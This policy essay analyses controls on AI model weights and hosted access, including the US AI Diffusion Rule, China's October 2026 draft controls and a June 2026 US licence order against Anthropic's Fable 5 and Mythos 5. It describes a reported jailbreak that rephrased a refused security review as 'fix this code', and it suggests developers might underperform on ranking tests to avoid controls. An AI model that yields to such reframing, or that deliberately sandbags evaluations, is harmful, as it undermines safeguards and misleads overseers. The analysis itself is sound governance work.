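Extra reasoning at run time can also make a system more capable without changing its weights or training compute. A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the answer that passes a check. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and so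 its attempts are not fully independent.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) predicted that this shift would undermine rules built on training compute, and that more companies, using more varied methods, would reach the frontier. He proposed that regulators also watch data, run-time computing and new algorithms. The essay appeared when several leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs, though Caputo acknowledged that others disputed the slowdown. Developers still do large training runs, as Kimi K3's size shows. Training compute still helps to identify which companies could build a frontier model from scratch, but it is a much weaker guide to what a small model inside a product can do.

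### One contract reader, built two ways

Suppose the Lisbon firm builds its contract reader twice. One version calls an American developer's model through a cloud company. The other uses an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which the firm has fine-tuned on several thousand leases and installs on each customer's own computers. The US government again wants one law office outside Europe to lose access. (Whether American law reaches the open weights at all is a separate matter.)

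| Condition | Hosted access | Fine-tuned open weights |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable party holds the item | Yes: the developer or the cloud company | The Lisbon firm and its customers, plus everyone who downloaded the original |
| That party can see the transfer | The cloud company sees the requests, and only the Lisbon firm sees the law office | The Lisbon firm sees its own sale, but not a download of the original |
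| It can tell permitted from forbidden use | Partly, if its contract lets it read the requests | Only from what the customer says before the sale |
| It can stop or reverse the transfer | Yes, within minutes, though perhaps for all the firm's customers | The firm can refuse new sales and updates, but not recall an installed copy unless it built in a licence check |

With hosted access, a cloud company that doesn't know the Lisbon firm's customers can only close the firm's whole account, which cuts off every customer. The fine-tuned version can be usefully controlled only at the Lisbon firm, before the software is installed.

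A complete cut-off of the hosted version affects the firm only until it finds a replacement. Suppose the firm tests both versions on 500 clauses, and the hosted model classifies 96% correctly and the open one 93%. Without the hosted model, the law office would get 15 more clauses wrong, and a careful lawyer might catch those mistakes. A customer who wanted working exploits for the V8 engine would have lost far more in July 2026, because Kimi K3 could not produce one that took full control of its target. Cutting off hosted access matters most for tasks that only the newest closed models can do, and AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open models have taken four to seven months to catch up on cyber tasks.

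## Controls on model weights, 2025–2026

A government can cut off hosted access only while the developer keeps the weights to itself, so two governments have tried to control the weights. The United States issued a rule in January 2025 that it never enforced. China published a draft in October 2026 and ordered companies to start registering exports the same day. Both governments left developers largely free to publish weights.

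### The American entry for weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, in a new entry, 4E091. BIS reasoned that the weights are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, and a rival may find it much easier to reverse-engineer those than to train new weights. BIS also considered theft a greater danger with weights than with chips, because a thief can copy the file and send it anywhere instantly.

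The entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending their weights to any country needed a licence. BIS would judge each application by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted.

A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States and eighteen allies, provided they kept the weights outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. Germany, France and Spain were on the list, but Portugal was not. A German software company could therefore have received controlled weights without a licence, while the Lisbon firm would have needed one. But the exception would not have helped the German company sell an offline contract reader, because a law office's computers would hardly meet the security guidelines.

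The rule restricted where American developers could put their servers but placed no new limits on using a model through an API or an app. BIS wanted the weights to stay in known, guarded places while customers around the world kept using the models.

### Published weights and weaker closed models

BIS required no licence for open weights and described this as its general practice. It cited a July 2024 report in which another part of the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

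The rule also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one. This resembled the older idea of foreign availability, and it meant that the control would cover fewer models whenever anyone, American or not, published the weights of a stronger one. If a company in Hangzhou had released an open model more powerful than half of the controlled closed models, that half would no longer have been controlled, regardless of BIS's views.

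An American developer with a controlled model would have needed permission to send the weights to one hospital in Lisbon, but not to post them publicly. The 2021 rule on hacking tools has the same inconsistency. For weights, BIS could rely on commercial self-interest, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and sells access to it is unlikely to give it away just to avoid applying for permission. That reasoning fails for a developer whose business depends on open releases.

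### Counting to 10²⁶

A legal trigger based on training compute has practical advantages. The developer knows the figure before the model is finished, and can therefore plan for the licence. It does not depend on anyone's choice of test. The computing power needed is also large enough to be hard to hide. Running at their full rated 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or about 117 days.

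Real training takes longer because chips rarely sustain their rated speed. In 2025 only a few companies could give that many chips to one model for that long.

Someone who holds a model's weights can count the parameters in minutes, but has to take the developer's word or inspect its training records to learn how many operations were used to train the model. A foreign buyer, a cloud company asked to store the weights or a customs officer would be relying on the seller's statement, as the governments did in the Toshiba Machine case.

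The threshold also missed capable models. Even if the chips had run at full 16-bit speed throughout, the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 would come to roughly 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit. V3 had caught up with GPT-4o, but the rule would not have covered it even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

### Weights made abroad, and the cloud companies

BIS (2025) wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights so that the control would also reach foreign companies that trained large models on American chips. It works like the rule for Huawei's processors, with a data centre in place of the chip factory. If a plant abroad, or a major component of one, consists of controlled advanced chips or servers, any weights above the threshold that it produces fall under American law wherever they go next. An Indian company that trained such a model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips would have needed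 an American licence to send its own weights to Singapore.

BIS added a note that foreign-made weights remain covered if they are fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise changed after the main training. Without it, a company could have quantized a controlled model and called the result a new model. The note did not cover distilled models, which share no weights with their source.

The rule also added a red flag to BIS guidance for cloud companies that help train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer based outside the listed countries. The company should ask whether the customer intends to export the finished weights. If so, it should apply for the licence or tell the customer to do so, because a company that helps with an unlicensed export may share responsibility for it. This was probably the most workable part of the scheme, because a cloud company can hardly overlook a customer that uses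 10,000 chips for four months, and it can ask about export before the weights exist.

### Why the rule never took effect

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and the security standards for storing weights were not due until January 2026. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. It said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners.

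Those objections mostly concern the chip provisions, which sorted countries into tiers and gave many of them a quota. BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights, which was removed because it was in the same document. Many accounts, including the newsletter AI Central, date the rescission to that May, but the rule stayed in the regulations until BIS formally cancelled it in November 2026. BIS did not enforce the rule during those eighteen months, so there are no licence applications, refusals or evasions from which to judge how a control on weights would have worked.

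### China's Announcement No. 48

China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, dates from 2001. In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

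Officials had been working towards this for months. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises reports that the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about limiting foreign downloads of their weights while still letting foreign customers use the models. According to people involved, the aim was to stop Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups. The October draft is less strict about downloads than those reports suggested.

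A blocked takeover helps to explain the emphasis on ownership. Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus said in August that it was independent again. *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣 2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, treats the case as an important spur to the new controls. In such a sale, the buyer gets the company that holds the weights, so the weights don't need to cross a border.

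### The draft's thresholds

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ training operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

It would also restrict models that offer services after training on "important" Chinese data, and prohibit the export of those trained on "core" data, whatever their size. Both categories come from China's data-security law and concern what a model might reveal about China more than what it can do.

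荣 applies the parameter test to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, falls short but ranks in the top ten. Of the four, the control could affect ERNIE 5.0 the most, because Baidu has kept its weights private, while the published versions of the other three already lie outside the control.

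The draft's three tests make it harder to evade than the American rule, though each has a weakness. Parameters are easy to count, and quantizing a model does not change the count, but a small model can outperform a large one. The ranking could catch a small distilled model that the other tests miss, but it is unstable. A model in ninth place this month may be fourteenth by spring. Public and private benchmarks also give different results, so an exporter needs to know which ranking applies. A Chinese developer that wanted to stay off the list would have some reason to do badly on the official test.

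The draft has its own limits for agents, which the American rule did not mention. Agent technology would be restricted if it meets any one of these sets of figures:

| Ability | Scale | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a job into a chain of 20 or more subtasks | 80% accuracy in dividing the job, 90% success on subtasks |
| Teamwork | 60 or more agents working at once | 85% consistency, in no more than twice the time one agent takes |
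| Using tools | 200 or more outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, 90% success when combining three or more |

These figures are less demanding than they look. An agent that succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time, with independent and uncorrected errors, finishes a chain of 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An agent could therefore fall under the planning limit while failing most of the long jobs it attempts. A company that tests its agent on harder tasks will also report lower scores. Agents that meet a high performance standard and mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would move from the restricted list to the prohibited one.

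Two other entries in the draft resemble Wassenaar's 2013 control on intrusion software. One would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the other would restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Both entries would probably cause the same trouble for defenders as the 2013 control did.

### Registration now, licences later

The announcement opened a comment period that ended on 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list since.

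One part has applied since 16 October. Anyone exporting a listed technology must register beforehand on the commerce ministry's website, and exports that had started but not finished by that date must also be registered. The duty covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, as happened with Manus. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list, then reports both parties, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

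Registration gives the ministry information but does not require an official's approval. The notices for published encryption code gave the American government information in much the same way after 2000. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an outlet affiliated with Chinese state media, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The outlet has an interest in presenting the system as easy to comply with. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, on 4 November, so the interim registration duty did not stop major releases.

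### What the Chinese draft leaves out

The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The commerce ministry's answers to reporters, published the same day, add exclusions for API access, use through an app or website, software sold as an online service, and light deployment on a user's own device, even when the model behind them is restricted. A spokesperson's answer carries less legal weight than the catalogue's wording, and lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that companies now want clearer operating guidance.

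Future open-source releases would need a licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically, more or less on filing. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. If the ministry later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, it could withdraw the automatic treatment without building a new system. BIS, by contrast, would have had to rewrite its rule to require licences for publication.

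The ministry also stated that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. American law does the opposite for chips, and briefly did for model weights. Its foreign direct product rule extends controls on a technology to products made with it. The Chinese draft would control only the transfer of the listed technology itself out of China, except in solar power, where it would also control some key equipment that embodies the technology.

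### Both rules applied to the contract reader

The table assumes that the Lisbon firm's product uses a model above the relevant thresholds, and that each rule is in force as written.

| Form | American rule of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | No new limit on users, but the developer needs a licence or exception to store the weights abroad | Outside the control |
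| Bundled weights | Licence for closed weights, none for published ones | Licence for a closed model installed abroad, unless it counts as light on-device use; published weights are outside |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Still controlled if the parent was; light changes to a published model would normally stay outside | Outside if the parent is already public and the work takes place in Lisbon |
| Distilled model | Depends on the new model's own training compute | Depends on its own compute, size and ranking, if it comes from China |
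| Agent | Covers only the weights inside it | Separate limits on agent technology, but an agent offered as an app or online service is outside |

The Chinese draft's boundary is least clear for bundled weights. If Baidu supplied ERNIE 5.0 for the offline contract reader, installing it on a server in a Lisbon law office would count as overseas local deployment under the ministry's answers, and would need a licence. Putting a much smaller version on each lawyer's laptop would probably count as light on-device use, which doesn't need one. Many products would fall between the two, such as a compressed model running on a single powerful workstation. If Baidu ran the same model on its own cloud in Europe, it could expect an automatic licence.

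Whether a fine-tuned model is controlled depends more on the status of its parent model than on the Lisbon firm's work. Under the American rule, a controlled model would have stayed controlled after further training on Portuguese leases. If the firm started from Qwen or Kimi weights that are already public, neither government could use these rules to restrict what it did next, and it could sell the result in any country the rules were meant to protect against. Other laws, including sanctions and end-use controls, might still apply.

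Neither rule does much to restrict distillation through an API, because no weights leave the developer's servers. Under the American control, the only thing to measure would have been the new model's compute. The Chinese ranking test could cover a distilled model based on its own ranking, but only if its developer were in China, and an open-source release would then qualify for an automatic licence.

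In both cases the strongest control point is the developer of a closed model, which holds the only copies of the weights, knows when it sends one and can refuse to. The developer also least needs a law, because it already guards the weights. The controls would add most where the developer's interests differ from the government's, for example when a start-up wants to sell itself to a foreign buyer, or when a developer wants to save money on security in an overseas data centre.

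### Is publishing weights speech?

The American rule avoided a constitutional argument by exempting published weights. Ending that exemption would require the government to license publication, which would raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights.

The case for protecting weights as speech starts from source code, which the appeals court in *Junger* treated as a way for programmers to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights partly so that others can examine, test and modify them, and a paper about a model is much harder to check without them. On this view, weights, like a musical score, can be expression even if few people can read them. Requiring a developer to get permission before posting them would then be a prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely accept.

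The reply is that a score communicates something to the musicians who read it, whereas nobody learns a model's ideas by reading its weights. Researchers study weights with instruments, much as they would study a machine, and the law allows a government to control a dangerous machine even if its inventor finds it interesting. Most people who download a model want it to do something for them. *Junger* itself allows courts to consider what code does, and a rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers, rather than its opinions, would have a fair chance of surviving that review.

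Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. A practical reason to agree is that, without them, the whole system could be struck down if a court later held that weights are speech, perhaps while a dangerous model was awaiting a decision. The protections could be simple. The *Bernstein* court objected to vague standards, open-ended delays and the lack of access to a judge, so a licensing law could meet those objections with a definite test, a deadline and a right to go to court.

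A number such as 10²⁶ would meet the demand for a definite test better than a general reference to national security, though it measures danger poorly. Court review would be a bigger change, because the export-control statute exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. The deadline is the hardest requirement to set. BIS reviewed encryption products within 30 days, but thoroughly testing a new model for hacking and biological risks could take longer. A developer of open models loses much of a release's value if competitors overtake it during the wait.

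Officials would answer that they deserve more time, because no one can recall weights after publication. Courts have sometimes accepted similar arguments. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that a mistake could not be undone. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. A restraint on publishing weights would last longer if only one company had the model, but it would lose its purpose just as quickly once another company published an equivalent.

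## Controls on access to a running model, June 2026 and after

The American rule on model weights and the Chinese draft both left foreign customers free to use a model that stays on its developer's servers. In the period between them, however, the US government for eighteen days in June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either of its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

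### A voluntary review and a launch, 2–10 June

On 2 June the Trump administration published an executive order on AI and security that created a voluntary process for developers to let government agencies examine a new model for 30 days before release. According to R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, the president had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after companies objected, and the final order ruled out any mandatory licence for frontier models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 5 June a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

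On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, with automatic filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside testing found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

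### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. That included giving access to a foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee in the United States.

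The requirement took effect immediately. Kahn (2026) reported shortly after midnight that Anthropic had disabled both models. Its other models kept running. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

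### Two accounts of the security flaw

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the method could make a cyber weapon operable, and called the export control a last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

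Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from the same abilities. Officials had just learned of a hole in those safeguards and could not know how large it was, which makes their worry easier to understand. According to a single-source report, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

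According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked for its cooperation. The company showed the research behind the complaint to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added some new ones, and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, so they asked the models to "fix this code". Moussouris pointed out that defenders do this kind of work every day, and concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

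Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic names, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit code.

The retest is the most specific evidence about the flaw, but it comes from Anthropic, which wanted the control lifted and chose the outside expert. It shows that the reported examples were ordinary, though a persistent attacker might have used the same trick on harder targets. The government did not publish its own evidence while the models were offline. The two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic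 surveillance or autonomous weapons. Critics therefore suspected that the control was a punishment, especially because officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the two sides applied different tests. Anthropic asked whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new. This is the old foreign availability argument, which helped free personal computers from export controls in 1989. The government appeared to ask only whether the model had a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks the government's test has more merit than its critics admit, because waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting too late. It is also easier to apply, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do, but nearly every frontier model would fail it.

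### Exemptions on 26 June and withdrawal on 30 June

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees and for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed offline, because the exemption depended on who the users were.

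The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. The next day Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on Anthropic's own services, while customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Lutnick explained that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, faster reports of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments involved checking who its customers were.

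The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 had found the same flaws, so a blocked user may get much the same answer. If the tests are right, the original flaw was minor, and the fix that ended the dispute did little to limit what customers could learn.

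### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks BIS had factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but knows of no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person in the world.

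The order also depended on treating the model as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology has to be know-how for some other item, and the letter did not name one. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit, because anyone who has them can run the model. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the flaw.

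The hardest step was showing that answering a prompt releases the model to the person who typed it. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 customer sends and receives text but does not see the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release.

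BIS had also issued three opinions on cloud services. The 2009 and 2014 opinions found that remote use was not an export, and the 2011 opinion concerned foreign administrators working for cloud companies. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the letter went out. BIS could change its interpretation, but it had not announced a change.

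One possible government reply was that access makes distillation possible, and so gives away the technology little by little. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort. Distillation also takes a very large number of prompts, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to bar every foreign customer.

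The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the user has plainly received information needed to develop a controlled item. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, and it is the stronger argument when applied to a particular answer. But the letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this ground, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

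Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already bars Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, but the statute it relies on exempts "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The Legion lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement while the case proceeded. Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to building and running its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the directive went beyond what the export-control statute allows and that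 the model's outputs are informational materials. The government withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether access is an export.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

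Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. Their reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. BIS has not repeated the June claim in a general rule, and its November 2026 rule on rented computing power did not depend on it.

### What happened to products and allied users

Legion is the best-documented case of a product maker that lost access, and it closely resembles the Lisbon firm. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it is an American company whose developers include Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, Legion calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That may overstate the harm, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, and Legion could still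 use the models it had relied on before. Legion argues that competitive ground lost during a suspension is lost for good. This is hard to reconcile with a suspension that also applied to its competitors, unless they were using another supplier's models.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, lost access while it was evaluating the models. Just Security reports that many allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A week earlier, the presidential memorandum had told American agencies to protect themselves against this kind of interruption. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

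Nobody appears to have counted the products that failed or the customers who changed supplier. The evidence comes from one lawsuit, press reports and commentators who mostly opposed the order. The most likely lasting effect is on buying decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own infrastructure and keep open-weight models in reserve. Since Chinese companies now release most of the leading open-weight models, some of these would probably be Chinese.

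### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to R Street, a customer opens an account by supplying an email address and filling in a form that does not ask about citizenship. The company can see the customer's internet address, but that shows only where someone is, and a cheap service can disguise it. Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or an organisation that is not incorporated there. A French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco counts as foreign, while an American working in Paris does not.

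Integrators could not fill the gap. Legion is American, so it would pass any check on a company's nationality, but its Canadian developers would fail a check on their own. An integrator usually knows which firm pays for its product, and perhaps the names of those who log in, but it has no reason to ask for their passports. Even when an employer knows its staff's nationalities for visa purposes, it does not normally share them with software suppliers.

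Even good document checks would have wrongly passed many foreign users. To use invented numbers, a check that wrongly passes 0.5% of 60 million foreign users lets 300,000 through. Under an order that covers any foreign person, serving each of them could be a violation. With a few hours to comply, the only safe course was to stop serving everyone. An order about customers in China, or about named organisations, would have been easier to follow, because suppliers already have billing addresses and company names. It would also have been closer to the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited.

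The episode shows that access to a running model can be cut off quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within about seven hours of receiving a letter, and no government had been able to force such a withdrawal of drone parts, encryption or chips. The weakness was in telling permitted users from forbidden ones.

### Checking who the customers are

Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify their customers. R Street points out that those laws do not apply to AI companies, but BIS has already applied the same idea to chips. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China requires the exporter to tell BIS how the buyer checks remote users and to list any remote users in certain countries, including China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Corporate registers help operators apply the November rule's headquarters test,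 though owners can hide behind shell companies.

These checks concern large customers that rent a lot of computing power. They suit a data centre with a few hundred customers better than a chat service with millions. After the June letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their business customers to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of AI users. But when Fable 5 came back, it was available worldwide, and the government did not publicly require nationality checks.

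The Cloud Security Act, introduced in the House on 26 June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). It would help where a provider already sees something suspicious, but would not give the provider a way to identify an integrator's customers.

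### Trusted partners and staged release

Trusted-partner release avoids the sorting problem by starting with a short list of approved organisations. The 26 June exemption worked this way. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its newest models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. Anthropic has kept its two versions since. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November version of Fable is available directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for the corresponding Mythos model.

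A supplier can investigate a few hundred applicants properly, and the government can see the list. There is little public evidence of how well the approved organisations guard their access. If the single-source report about a China-linked group is true, someone got into Mythos while it was available only to chosen partners. Approval also favours large American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners when Fable 5 was about to go back on sale worldwide.

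Staged release widens access from government testers to approved partners and then to the public. Its value depends on who has the model before the public does. AISI estimates that open-weight models reach the cyber skills of closed ones in four to seven months, so a 30-day review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of that time. Defenders who have the model during those 30 days can start repairing their systems. During the June shutdown, Anthropic's security partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks along with everyone else.

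Government testing before release did not prevent the June dispute. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models under agreements with the main developers, but no published standard connects a test result to a restriction. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could write technical thresholds into the temporary holding class it used for geospatial software, so that every developer would know what triggers a control. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. The method in the Amazon report would score low on added ability by Anthropic's tests, but high on ease of use because the prompt was a plain request to fix some code. The scale does not yet specify how a government should weigh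 those two scores against each other.

### When an integrator stands in between

Filters are the one control here that works without knowing the customer. They examine the text of a request, so they work the same way whether it comes from a subscriber or from a product that thousands of people use. But the text alone rarely shows whether a person asking for a flaw in some code owns that code. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. This lets the supplier see more of what passes through an integrator, but it is a drawback for a product like the contract reader, whose customers are lawyers with a duty of confidentiality.

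Approval of a partner does not extend to its customers. The June exemption covered organisations and their employees. If an approved security company had built Mythos 5 into a scanning product for hospitals, a Canadian hospital using the product would still have been a foreign person with access to the model, so the licence requirement would have applied again. If Anthropic had not prevented resale and the company had not reported its customers, neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department would have known that the hospital had access.

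## Duties on developers, product makers and users, 2024–2026

Licences and access controls work only if someone knows who the customer is, and in June 2026 neither Anthropic nor its integrators knew enough to comply. Market rules instead place duties on a company that wants to sell a product in the EU, the United States or China, wherever the product's parts came from. If the company fails to meet them, a regulator can fine it or ban the product. Most of these rules are meant to protect buyers and bystanders, so they do little to keep a capability from a foreign army. But they make an identifiable company responsible for the AI in its product, even when nobody controls the model itself.

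### What a model developer owes an integrator

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes the provider of a model from the provider of a system that uses it. A provider develops or commissions the model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The American developer is the provider of the model behind the online contract reader, and the Lisbon firm is the provider of the reader itself. A model counts as general-purpose, roughly, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

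Since August 2025 the provider of a general-purpose model has had to give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the minimum includes the tasks the model is meant to perform and the types of system it can be built into. Other items in the Act's annex include the licence, the acceptable-use policy, the maximum length of inputs and a description of the training data.

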